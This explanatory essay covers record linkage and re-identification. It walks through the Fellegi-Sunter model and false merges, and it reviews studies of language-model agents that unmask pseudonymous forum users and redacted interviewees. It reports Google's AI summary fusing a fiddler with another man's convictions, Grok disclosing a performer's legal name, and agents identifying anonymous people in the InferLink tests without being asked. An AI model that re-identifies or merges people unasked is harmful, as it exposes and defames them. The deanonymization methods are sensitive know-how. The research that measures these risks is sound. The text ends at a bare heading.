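Halbert Dunn, who ran the American office of vital statistics, coined the term "record linkage" in 1946. He described each person's life as a book that starts with a birth record and ends with a death record, and linkage as binding its pages together. Public health researchers still link records when they match a cancer registry to death certificates. Computer scientists usually call this entity matching or entity resolution.

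Deduplication, which merges repeated facts about one person, comes after linkage and is easier. Database engineers also use the word for linkage within a single list. Re-identification is linkage in which one record, like the forum post, has no real name on it, so a correct link exposes something that record's author held back.

An agent can make a false merge, which treats two people as one, or a false split, which treats one person as two. Requiring stronger evidence to link two pages reduces false merges but causes more false splits.

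### Turning agreement into a probability

Much linkage software is based on a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, $m$, is the probability that the records agree on that field if they describe the same person. It is below 1 because people move and marry, and clerks mistype. The second, $u$, is the probability that the records agree on that field if they describe different people, which depends mostly on how common the value is.

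The ratio $m/u$ measures how strongly an agreement favours a match. Two records of one person nearly always share a birth year and records of two people rarely do, so agreement on birth year is strong evidence, as Dasanaike (2026) explains in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. Agreement on sex is weak evidence, because about half of all strangers agree on it too. The ratios multiply the prior odds, meaning the odds of a match before anyone has compared a field:

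$$\text{odds of a match} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{m_1}{u_1} \times \frac{m_2}{u_2} \times \cdots$$

If about 10 million people could be the runner, the prior odds that she is the physiotherapist are 1 in 10 million. Suppose the race organiser also prints runners' occupations, and all three fields agree. With invented values for $m$ and $u$, the calculation goes like this:

| Field that agrees | $m$ | $u$ | $m/u$ | Odds so far | Chance of a match |
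| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 9,500 | 0.00095 | about 0.1% |
| Town | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.855 | about 46% |
| Profession | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 | 342 | about 99.7% |

Counting people gives roughly the same answers. One person in 10,000 has the name, so there are about 1,000 other Dana Whitlocks among the 10 million. About one of them lives in the town, so a page that gives only the name and town is about equally likely to describe her or the physiotherapist. The chance that this namesake is also a physiotherapist is only 1 in 500.

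The actual results page doesn't list an occupation, and a missing field doesn't change the odds. The probability that the staff page and the marathon results describe the same person therefore remains 46%, although most readers would assume without question that they do.

When a field disagrees, it multiplies the odds by $(1-m)/(1-u)$ instead. For the town, this factor is about 0.1, compared with 900 when the towns agree. Disagreement is the weaker evidence because people move house. A physiotherapist called Dana Whitlock in another city would have about a 4% probability of being the same person.

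Fellegi and Sunter then set two cut-offs. The software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to review. They proved that, for any given pair of error rates, this rule leaves the fewest cases for review. An agent running by itself has no reviewer, so it must either link or reject the 46% case.

fastLink and Splink, which Dasanaike describes as the most widely used implementations of the model, estimate $m$ and $u$ from the data, so nobody has to label thousands of pairs by hand. The software starts with guessed values, calculates each pair's chance of being a match, re-estimates the values from those chances, and repeats until the values stabilize. This requires many records with the same fields. A search agent has a few dozen web pages with hardly any fields in common, which is presumably why IcebergExplorer,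 the agent built by Chen and colleagues, has a language model rate its own confidence instead. But even when two pages agree on everything, they don't show how many other people share those details, so the language model has to rely on prior knowledge or a guess.

If one person in 1,000 were called Dana Whitlock, rather than one in 10,000, a matching name and town would give about an 8% probability that the two pages describe the same person, instead of 46%. Software that uses one average value of $u$ for all names will therefore overestimate the probability of a match for common names.

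### When the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that among pairs of different people, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. Names and towns are not independent, because relatives often share both.

Suppose the Whitlocks have lived in the town for generations and often name girls after their aunts, so that 5% of the other Dana Whitlocks live there rather than 0.1%. The ratio for the town falls from 900 to 18. If physiotherapy also runs in the family, and 5% of the namesakes in town practise it, the ratio for profession falls from 400 to 16. With the same three agreements, the probability that the two pages describe the same person falls from 99.7% to about 21%.

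An agent can also count one fact several times. If two pages both mention a physiotherapist who works at a clinic and treats injuries, the last two details add almost no evidence that the pages describe the same person, because they are true of most physiotherapists. Agents that break pages into short, separate facts will produce many such near-duplicates.

Copying does more damage because it can make one site's mistake look like independent confirmation. Suppose a people-search site has wrongly listed the physiotherapist's clinic and another woman's marathon time under one Dana Whitlock. An agent finds that the listing agrees with the staff page on name, town and profession, and with the race results on name, town and finishing time. But the site copied these details from both pages, so the listing would agree with them whoever the runner was. The true $u$ is therefore close to 1, and the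 agreements are almost no evidence that the two women are the same person. An agent that doesn't detect the copying will count them as full evidence.

### Choosing which records to compare

Comparing every record in one list with every record in another soon becomes impractical, since two lists of a million people make a trillion pairs. Linkage systems therefore begin with blocking, which means comparing only records that share a simple attribute, such as a state or the first letter of a surname. When an AI agent searches for a physiotherapist called Dana Whitlock, the search engine does most of the blocking, because the agent compares only the pages the search returns.

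Later comparisons can't recover a match that blocking has missed. If Dana published a student paper under her maiden name, a search for "Whitlock" probably won't return it, and the agent then can't consider it. Blocking also means that an agent starting from the search results can't count Dana's name as evidence of a match, because every page in the results has it. The agent should start from odds of about 1 in 1,000, to account for the other Dana Whitlocks, and then compare the town.

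Older systems compare spellings, which is a poor guide to whether two names refer to the same person. Dasanaike notes that one common similarity score gives "Robert" and "Roberta" 0.97 out of 1, but "Robert" and "Bob" 0.50. Text embeddings partly solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. "Physio" and "physical therapist" therefore have similar embeddings even though they share few letters.

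For each record, Dasanaike's system, EnsembleLink, takes the 30 closest candidates by embedding and the 30 closest by spelling, then scores only those with slower, more thorough models. Looking up 1,000 records among a million takes about ten minutes on a single graphics processor, without a blocking key.

### What a language model adds

An embedding condenses each page into numbers before the pages are compared. A language model can read both pages together and use details that no one thought to make into a field. If one page describes a Dana Whitlock who retired after 40 years of teaching, and another describes a Dana Whitlock with a seven-year-old child, a model can infer that they are probably different women, although no two fields contradict each other. Models can also use background knowledge. Dasanaike's *EnsembleLink* (2026), an earlier paper on the same system, gives the example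 that South Ozone Park is a neighbourhood in New York City.

Researchers have tried language models on matching since about 2020. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), early models needed training on labelled pairs, but by 2022 GPT-3 could beat a leading trained system on four of seven datasets when given a few examples.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, isolated the benefit of reading two records together. They trained versions of one model family, Qwen3, on nine datasets and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. At the largest size, models that encoded each record separately averaged 81.5 out of 100. Those that read both records together averaged 84.1 when they gave a score and 87.7 when they wrote "yes" or "no". The gaps widened on datasets the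 models hadn't trained on, where the averages were 30.3, 64.9 and 73.8 respectively. An agent's situation is closer to this second test, because web pages vary widely in layout. However, the records described products, books, academic papers and films, and people may be harder to tell apart than films.

Dasanaike tested record linkage on people. He searched a million voter records for North Carolina voters who had moved house between 2023 and 2025, using little more than full name and birth year. Every method scored about 97, including fastLink and Splink, so language models add little when records are clean. He then removed the true match for one voter in five, so the correct result for those voters was no match. The methods still linked between 1% and 9% of them to a stranger. The rate was lowest when GPT-5.2 judged candidate pairs directly.

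Those false links matter more for an agent than the overall score, because an obscure person may have only two or three pages, and most of the pages a search returns will be about somebody else. Dasanaike tuned most of the methods to maximise F1, which weights a false merge and a missed match equally. A stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false links.

Dasanaike tested methods for matching names of people, organisations and places written in Arabic, Chinese and other languages to their English forms. Spelling-based methods failed almost completely. fastLink scored 5.5, while EnsembleLink scored 75.9. But EnsembleLink also wrongly linked 34% of the names that had no true match, and the method using GPT-5.2 wrongly linked 29%. The systems had only names to compare, and a more capable model can't make up for evidence missing from the record.

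Larger models aren't always more precise. In the film dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, two different films almost never shared a title in the training data but often did in the test data. Among the models that gave scores, precision fell from 97% to 76% as size grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the larger models relied more heavily on the shortcut of treating films with the same title as the same film. A model that matches people could make a similar mistake if it learned that the same name means the same person, since many people share names such as David Smith.

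Some of those apparent errors may have been correct answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two records for *From Time to Time*, both directed by Julian Fellowes, which count as different films because their years and running times are said to differ. The running times, "95 minutes" and "1 hr. 35 min.", are the same. The years are 2009 and 2012, and the later one could easily be the date of a home release. If many of the dataset's labels are like this one, the larger models were right more often than their scores suggest. The broader concern remains, because a model trained on data where shared names are rare has had little chance to learn how weak a shared name can be as evidence.

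Librarians and publishers face this problem because many scientists publish under the same name. *LEAD* (2025) tackles it by combining embeddings with a graph of authors, without any labelled examples. *RATE* (2026), a system for finding expert peer reviewers, gives a language model a list of instructions. The main one is to treat namesakes at the same institution as one author, and the prompt also ranks the institution above the department. Two people called Wei Zhang, one in chemistry and one in law at the same university, would therefore become a single expert, and a researcher who changed institutions would become two. A more cautious rule keeps each paper that lists no institution separate.

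An agent can also search for more evidence. Dasanaike had an agent with web search check 100 of EnsembleLink's matches, half of them from the quarter with the lowest confidence. The agent reached no verdict on about a third, mostly obscure entities or names shared by several people or places. It was right on more than 90% of the rest. Declining to answer is good behaviour for a checker, but someone who wants a finished profile may see it as a fault.

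The confidence figures that agents attach to their links may be unreliable. The system built by Lin and colleagues gave its identification of one volunteer 85% confidence in some parts of its evidence and 100% in others, where the only basis was a single account on one platform.

### From pairs of pages to whole people

Comparing pages two at a time produces a list of accepted matches, which the agent must then group into people. The simplest method is to treat all pages connected by a chain of matches as describing one person. If page A matches page B and B matches C, then A and C are grouped together even if they have nothing in common. This is useful because Dana's staff page and her photo caption might connect only through a third page. But it also means that a single false match can do a lot of harm, since it merges all the pages connected to either of the two matched pages.

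Suppose a second Dana Whitlock, a bookkeeper with a fraud conviction, used to live in the same town, and each woman appears on 40 pages. The agent should reject all 1,600 possible pairings of a page about one with a page about the other. If it wrongly accepts one pair in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false link is about 80%. One false link is enough to join all 80 pages into a single profile, which would attribute the bookkeeper's fraud conviction, home address and ex-husband to the physiotherapist.

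A search agent can reach the same result gradually, since each of the bookkeeper's pages that it accepts makes her next one more likely to match. Stricter clustering rules can require a new page to match most of the pages already in the group, or reject any group that contains two different birth dates. These rules prevent many false merges but also reject some true links. The charity's donor list, with its "D. Whitlock", would match hardly any other pages, and a mistyped birth date would split one woman's pages into two groups.

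When Lin and colleagues switched off the stage that joins aliases and duplicate entries, a single volunteer's traces stayed in disconnected pieces. Across ten volunteers, 42% of fields had contradictory values without that stage, compared with 18% with it. An agent that hardly merges anything is therefore not a safe default, because it also makes worse profiles.

### False merges as a harm

A profile that contains a false merge cannot be defended as only repeating public facts. No page reports that a physiotherapist called Dana Whitlock committed fraud. The agent created that claim by joining a true record about her to a true record about a bookkeeper, and it may cite both correctly. Dana cannot fix the error by taking down her own pages, because the damaging ones are about the bookkeeper. The merge also wrongs the bookkeeper if it gives her old address to a stranger looking for a physiotherapist.

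False splits can also hurt people. A woman checking on a man before a first date may miss a conviction recorded under his former name, and an employer may fail to find a nurse's licence issued under her maiden name. But the searcher usually chooses how strict the matching is, and often has good reason to tolerate false merges. A landlord who misses a real fraudster may lose months of rent, but after turning away the wrong Dana Whitlock still has other applicants. So the landlord will prefer a tool that flags too many people, and applicants flagged by mistake may be refused a home.

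TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold a product that worked much like this. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the product compared only the first and last names of credit applicants with a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If the names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the person's credit report. On the illustrative numbers above, a match on name alone means a 0.1% chance that two records describe the same person.

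In 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, got the alert, and refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the copy he received left out the alert. TransUnion mentioned the potential match only in a separate letter sent a day later. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

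Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters over about seven months. The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them could seek damages in federal court over the inaccurate files, because TransUnion had sent only those people's reports to businesses. The majority did not count a misleading alert in a file that no outsider had seen as a concrete harm, which excluded the other 6,332. The vote was 5–4, with Justice Clarence Thomas and the Court's three liberals dissenting (SCOTUSblog, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*).

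An AI agent's profile would more often resemble the 1,853 cases in TransUnion v. Ramirez in which a credit report went to a third party than the 6,332 in which none did. The agent delivers the profile immediately to whoever asked for it, so any false merge reaches an outsider too. The person profiled can't dispute the error until they learn of it. Ramirez learned of his when a car salesman told him that his name was on a terrorist list.

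### The duty of accuracy in American law

Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970. It requires agencies that compile reports on people to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so an agency can make a mistake without breaking the law if its procedures were reasonable. Agencies must also show people what is in their files and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. If an agency wilfully violates someone's rights under the Act, that person can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss.

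In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that oversees credit reporting, advised that matching on names alone could never meet this standard. Its opinion (Federal Register, 2021) cites 2.4 million Americans with the surname Smith and a court's estimate of more than 125,000 people called David Smith. The Bureau also warned that false matches are more likely for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, whose surnames are less varied on average, according to Orrick's *CFPB affirms name-only matching practices violate FCRA* (2021). This is the problem of the average $u$ again, and it means a matching rule can discriminate without using race.

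The Bureau withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025. It also withdrew most of its other guidance after the change of administration, the law firm Hudson Cook (2026) reports. The Act has not changed, and the Bureau had noted in its *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching* that courts had repeatedly reached the opinion's conclusion on their own. A company that matches on names alone can therefore still lose in court.

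It is less clear whether the Act covers AI profiles. It applies to businesses that regularly assemble information about people and supply it to others for decisions about matters such as credit, insurance, jobs or housing. It does not apply to the patient with the bad knee. Many people-search sites try to avoid being covered by forbidding customers to use their reports for such decisions.

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which sells software for ranking job applicants, may help settle whether AI profiles used in hiring count as consumer reports. The plaintiffs allege that the company scrapes social media profiles and other online data to assess applicants. They argue that these assessments are consumer reports and that applicants never get to correct them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They filed in a California state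 court in January 2026, and the case had moved to federal court by late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). If they win, companies that sell AI profiles for hiring will owe applicants much the same duties that TransUnion owed Ramirez.

### A fiddler and another man's convictions

Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation near Halifax in December 2025. The organisers cancelled after reading false claims online that he had been convicted of internet luring and sexual assault. Google's AI-generated search summary had combined his biography with that of another man, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador (*Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation*, The Globe and Mail, 2025).

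The two men shared only a last name. Even TransUnion's software had also required the first name to match. Google's product searches, reads and merges pages, though it isn't an agent designed to profile people. Here it produced a false merge that most people would have avoided by reading the first names.

The First Nation apologised, and Google amended the result, according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026). MacIsaac feared for his safety and is suing Google for $1.5 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Fiddler Sues Google After A.I. Wrongly Calls Him a Sex Offender*. He was in a better position than most victims of a false merge would be, because he learned the reason for the cancellation, he is well known enough for a national newspaper to take up his case, and anyone who searched his name could see roughly what the organisers had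 seen. Dana Whitlock would have had none of these advantages if a clinic had quietly dropped her from a shortlist because of a private dossier.

### More data about everyone

Some false merges happen because software doesn't use available information that would easily prevent them. Comparing first names would have been enough in MacIsaac's case. TransUnion could have compared birth dates, which credit agencies hold and which the Treasury's list gives for many of its entries.

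The two Dana Whitlocks who have lived in one town are harder to tell apart because the pages about them may not contain enough information. More fields would help. EnsembleLink scored 70 when Dasanaike matched foreign place names to English ones by name alone, and 95 when he added the country and region. For people, the most useful field is often the date of birth. Only about one in 22,000 random pairs of adults shares a date of birth, so a match on it is stronger evidence than a match on Dana's name. With the numbers used earlier, a match on both her name and full date of birth would give about a 95% chance that two pages describe the same person, without using her town or profession.

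But the agent then needs Dana's date of birth, which none of her five pages gives and which is also useful to identity thieves. An agent that leaves it out to protect her is more likely to wrongly attribute the bookkeeper's conviction to her. The GDPR requires personal data to be both accurate and limited to what is necessary. Comparing hashed birth dates doesn't remove the conflict between these requirements, because somebody still has to collect the dates.

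An agent can avoid the conflict by leaving out every page it isn't sure of, or by reporting that two women in the town may share the name. This lowers recall without reducing anyone's privacy, and it would be the right choice for a question about a knee. It is less likely to satisfy a bank or a landlord, who will want to know which Dana Whitlock is applying. To find out, the agent needs the dates of birth of both the bookkeeper and the physiotherapist, and perhaps of the other Dana Whitlocks. It would have to collect details about women nobody had asked about in order to leave them out of the profile.

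## Re-identification: attaching a name to a pseudonymous account or an anonymised record

Re-identification means attaching a name to a pseudonymous account or an anonymised record, such as a hospital file or an interview transcript. Researchers often call it deanonymization. Unlike the pages that might have described the wrong Dana Whitlock, the forum post has no name on it, so an agent that links it to the physiotherapist has re-identified her.

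Linking a pseudonymous account to a name adds more to a profile than most other links. People use a pseudonym to keep their writing apart from their name, so the account tends to contain what they leave out elsewhere. A correct link also adds the account's whole history. If "tapering_again" has posted for six years about a marriage and a debt as well as a diagnosis, Dana's profile now includes all of it.

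### Hospital records and film ratings

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out about 87% of Americans. Each is a quasi-identifier, a detail that can identify a person only in combination with others. Birth date and sex divide people under 80 into about 58,000 groups, and an average ZIP code had only about 8,000 residents, so most people shared their birth date and sex with no one else in their ZIP code. Even in a town of 40,000, like Dana's, roughly half the residents would have a unique combination of the two. Sweeney had already identified the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous hospital data by matching these three details against his city's voter roll.

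Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later showed that a person's tastes can identify them too. Netflix had published the film ratings of nearly half a million customers, with numbers in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov linked some of these records to public reviews on the film site IMDb, and needed only a handful of ratings per person. Their method gave more weight to films that few people had rated, for the same reason that a rare surname is better evidence than a common one.

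Both attacks needed data arranged in tables. Forum posts don't list details such as occupation or finishing time in separate columns, so someone had to read the posts, notice distinctive details and search for them elsewhere. Lermen and colleagues tested how much of this work a language model can do.

### Naming the person behind an account

A test that unmasked people who are really anonymous would harm them, and Lermen and colleagues point out that nobody could check its answers. So they studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, web addresses and anything else that would lead straight to the person, but kept employers, universities and hobbies. An agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was.

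It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its recall was 67% and its precision 90%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. It did worse on two groups from Reddit. Among 25 people who posted in academic forums, it got 13 right and 5 wrong, and among 36 people discussing software careers, it got 9 right and 1 wrong. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the career posts, once stripped of direct identifiers, could have come from almost any software engineer.

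### Interviews with the names removed

The most realistic test so far arose from 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025, with some identifying details redacted. In them, an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The interviewees included 125 scientists, who were asked to describe a recent research project.

Within a day, a researcher at Northeastern University had told Anthropic that agents could identify some of the scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, reports that 24 of the 125 scientists mentioned a published work, and that an agent with web search found the work in six cases. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A publication with one author identifies the speaker, as with the theses among the six, but a paper with five authors leaves five possibilities. The agent was also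 very confident about a seventh interview, which Li did not count because the project was apparently still under review. That scientist may become identifiable when the paper comes out, even if the transcript stays the same.

Some of the scientists interviewed said things they might not want colleagues to read, such as doubts about their own technical skills, criticism of collaborators, and descriptions of AI use that a journal or employer might forbid. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so a participant who read it could reasonably have expected the redaction to protect their privacy.

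Several teams, including Lermen and colleagues, have since tried to identify people in the same interviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, and Wen and Li (2026) did so in *AgentDoxx*. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) used the interviews to test ways of rewriting text, which first required finding out which interviews were vulnerable to re-identification.

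| Study | Interviews covered | Matches | What counted as a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li | 125 scientists, 24 attempted | 6 | The publication described, checked by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 125 scientists, 33 attempted | 9 | A named person, checked by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists | 6 | A named person whom several clues and public evidence support |
| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | All 1,250 | 53 | A person or a small group, such as a paper's authors |
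| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The same person in at least three of four runs |

None of these teams had a list of the interviewees, so the counts are judgments. Lermen and colleagues' agent named 11 scientists, and they rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record. Wen and Li repeated the search to check whether the agent gave the same answer. They had candidates for 73 interviews, and only 43 passed this check. Repetition removes lucky guesses but not consistent mistakes. If an interviewee has no web presence but a colleague in the same laboratory does, an agent may well name the colleague every time.

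By their own counts, Lermen and colleagues matched about 7% of the scientists, and Wen and Li matched 3.4% of all interviewees. Both rates are far below the 67% for Hacker News, and both come from people who had not linked their words to their names.

### Matching accounts in bulk

An open-web search gives only one recall figure and one precision figure, and it doesn't show how much the search engine contributed to the result. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that searches a fixed pool of candidates in stages. First, a language model extracts potentially identifying details from a person's posts into a summary. The system converts this summary into an embedding and retrieves the candidates with the most similar embeddings. A more capable model then reasons about this shortlist, picks the best match or none, and checks its choice. Finally, the system ranks its matches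 by confidence so that it can discard the weak ones.

They tested it on three datasets with known answers. In the first, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Someone profiling Dana would also work from a known name to an unknown account. For the other two datasets, they split individual Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves. One dataset separated a user's posts in the main film forum from their posts in smaller film forums, and the other separated a user's comments from before and after a one-year gap.

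| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Earlier method at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit before and after a gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

Their headline result is up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near zero for the best method without a language model. The closest figures in the detailed results are the 67.3% above and 68.3% for LinkedIn when the pool is cut to 1,000 candidates.

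The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier method, which adapts the Netflix attack that Narayanan and Shmatikov designed for ratings. Here it had to work with lists of employers and skills, film ratings that a model had guessed from the tone of a comment, or the names of the forums a person posted in. Its near-zero scores are good evidence that language models can re-identify people from ordinary writing that older software couldn't use, but Ko and colleagues found that the earlier method still does well on real Netflix ratings.

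Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, in which the model judges a shortlist produced by embedding search. On the LinkedIn task, embeddings alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision, and adding the reasoning stage raised recall to 45.1% at the same precision. Embedding search can usually get the right person onto the shortlist but is bad at distinguishing between similar people.

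### Required precision, pool size and amount of writing

A stricter cut-off means fewer wrong names but also lower recall. Raising precision from 90% to 99% lowered recall by about nine points on the LinkedIn task and 29 on the Reddit accounts split by time.

More candidates mean more people who resemble the target by chance. With the required precision held at 90%, recall on the LinkedIn task fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, where $N$ is the number of candidates:

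$$\text{recall in percent} \approx 98.4 - 8.9 \log_{10} N$$

Doubling the number of candidates lowers the re-identification rate by less than three percentage points, so a large crowd gives much less protection than one might hope. Extrapolating this trend gives a rate of about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. However, 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest pool the researchers tested, and the paper describes a similar extrapolation for Reddit as coarse.

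People are also easier to re-identify when they have written more. In the film forums, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users with one film in common between their two halves and 48.1% for those with ten or more. A single post would usually be much safer than a long-running account, though Dana's post is unusually specific.

### Links that nobody asked for

Ko and colleagues used the Netflix data to test whether a general-purpose agent could repeat the old attack without a specialist to design it. They drew 1,000 customers at random, took a few ratings from each, changed about half of those ratings by one star, and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. They then gave the agent the altered ratings and plain instructions to find the matching customer.

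With only two ratings to go on, GPT-5 found the right customer 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the classical method when it allowed dates to differ by up to 14 days. Allowing 21 days, which matches the blurring of the dates, raised the classical method's score to 60.2%, so a fairer estimate of GPT-5's lead is about 19 points instead of 23. Claude 4.5 scored only 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method scored above 97%. The agents' main advantage is that nobody had to write the matching rules, which mostly reduces cost.

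Ko and colleagues also used search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006, again with numbers in place of names. Reporters identified one woman from them at the time. The researchers picked 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access named 10 of the people, and the researchers confirmed those identifications against public evidence. Because they chose histories rich in clues, the result doesn't show how often this would work on search histories in general. It does show that an agent can still link people's names to searches they made two decades ago, including searches about illnesses and debts.

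In these experiments, the agent was told to identify someone. Ko and colleagues' InferLink benchmark tests what happens when it isn't. Each test has two tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person is in both. The same tables come with three different requests. In one example, an analyst asks whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more, which requires both tables but no names. The other two requests are to find anyone who is in both tables, or to find a particular customer among the anonymous reviewers. Each figure below averages 60 tests.

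| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find this person in the anonymous table | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 identified the anonymous person in about three-quarters of the tests where nobody had asked it to. The test design partly explains this result. Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that need both tables, so the model had a good reason to compare them. A careful human analyst might also notice the match, given ten rows and some deliberately distinctive details. But GPT-5 completed most of the same analyses while making the link in only 13% of tests, so the analyses rarely required identifying the person.

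Real data would be harder, since it contains near-duplicates and people with no match. The result is still relevant to Dana, because an agent that treats every matching detail as a useful discovery may identify "tapering_again" even though the patient only asked about a knee.

### Who is in the test sets

Researchers can check an agent's identifications only if they already know who the people are, so tests favour people who have disclosed their identities. The 338 Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles, so they had no reason to be careful in their posts about where they worked or studied. Removing the links afterwards doesn't make the posts any more guarded. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* also notes that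 the people identified were not trying to limit what others could learn about them.

Splitting one Reddit account in two avoids this problem, because the user need not have linked it to anything. But the halves may be easier to match than two accounts kept separate on purpose, because one person wrote both under the same pseudonym and had no reason to sound different in each. Somebody who opens a second account to discuss an illness probably avoids mentioning the dog, employer and favourite football team they often discuss on the first. The accounts split by time also came from people with at least 200 comments over three years or more. And matching two pseudonymous halves doesn't identify anyone until one of them can be tied to a real person.

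Wen and Li tried to create interviews like Anthropic's for which the interviewees' identities were known. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work. A language model wrote an interview for each person using facts from their web pages, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The best five of 15 configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people, and two of those five used models that anyone can download.

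Those figures are about 14 times the 3.4% that Wen and Li confirmed among the real interviews. Part of the gap must come from method, because they used a smaller model on the real interviews and required repeated agreement. Differences between the people probably explain much of the rest. Those on r/IAmA were publicising themselves, and every clue in a synthetic interview was taken from the web, whereas a real interviewee can mention a project that no web page describes.

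In the same study, three downloadable models named between 15% and 28% of the 822 people from memory alone. This complicates the earlier finding that models know little about ordinary people without searching, although journalists, filmmakers and company founders are far from ordinary.

Because of the selection problem, published recall figures are too high for careful people, but they can still be identified. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012, according to CyberScoop. She said her legal name had not been public before.

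### When the right person isn't there

Precision has a different bias, because every target in the main tests had a match to find. Outside a test, the person behind an account may not be on LinkedIn, or may have no public page at all. Any name the system gives in those cases belongs to somebody else.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let $\pi$ be the share of targets who are in the candidate pool, $r$ the share of those whom the system names correctly, $w$ the share of those for whom it gives a wrong name, and $f$ the share of absent targets for whom it gives any name at all. Then

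$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a data broker wants to put names to 10,000 accounts on a patients' forum, using a system that scored 54% recall and 90% precision in a test where every target was in the pool of candidates. At those rates, for every 100 account holders who are in the pool, it names 54 correctly and 6 wrongly. Assume that it also gives a wrong name to 5% of those who are not in the pool. This rate is invented, but it is slightly lower than the 6% for people in the pool.

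| Accounts with a match in the pool | Correct names | Wrong names, right person in the pool | Wrong names, right person absent | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5,400 | 600 | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 2,700 | 300 | 250 | 83% |
| 10% | 540 | 60 | 450 | 51% |
| 1% | 54 | 6 | 495 | 10% |

The system is equally good in every row. About half the names it gives are wrong if one account in ten has a match, and nine out of ten are wrong if only one in a hundred does. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated system should make no more wrong guesses about average people than about their test subjects. Even if that is right, $f$ and $w$ stay steady but precision still falls when fewer accounts have a match, because there are fewer correct names relative to wrong ones.

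The broker could raise the cut-off, but choosing the right one requires knowing $\pi$, and nobody has a list of which forum users are on LinkedIn. Lermen and colleagues calculate that a suitably strict version of their Reddit attack would keep 90% precision, with about 9% recall, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. Their data can't really support this, because reaching that precision at that base rate means the system can wrongly name only about one absent target in a million. They tested it on 5,000 absent targets, so the result must depend on seeing no wrong names among them. Seeing none is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

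### Naming a stranger

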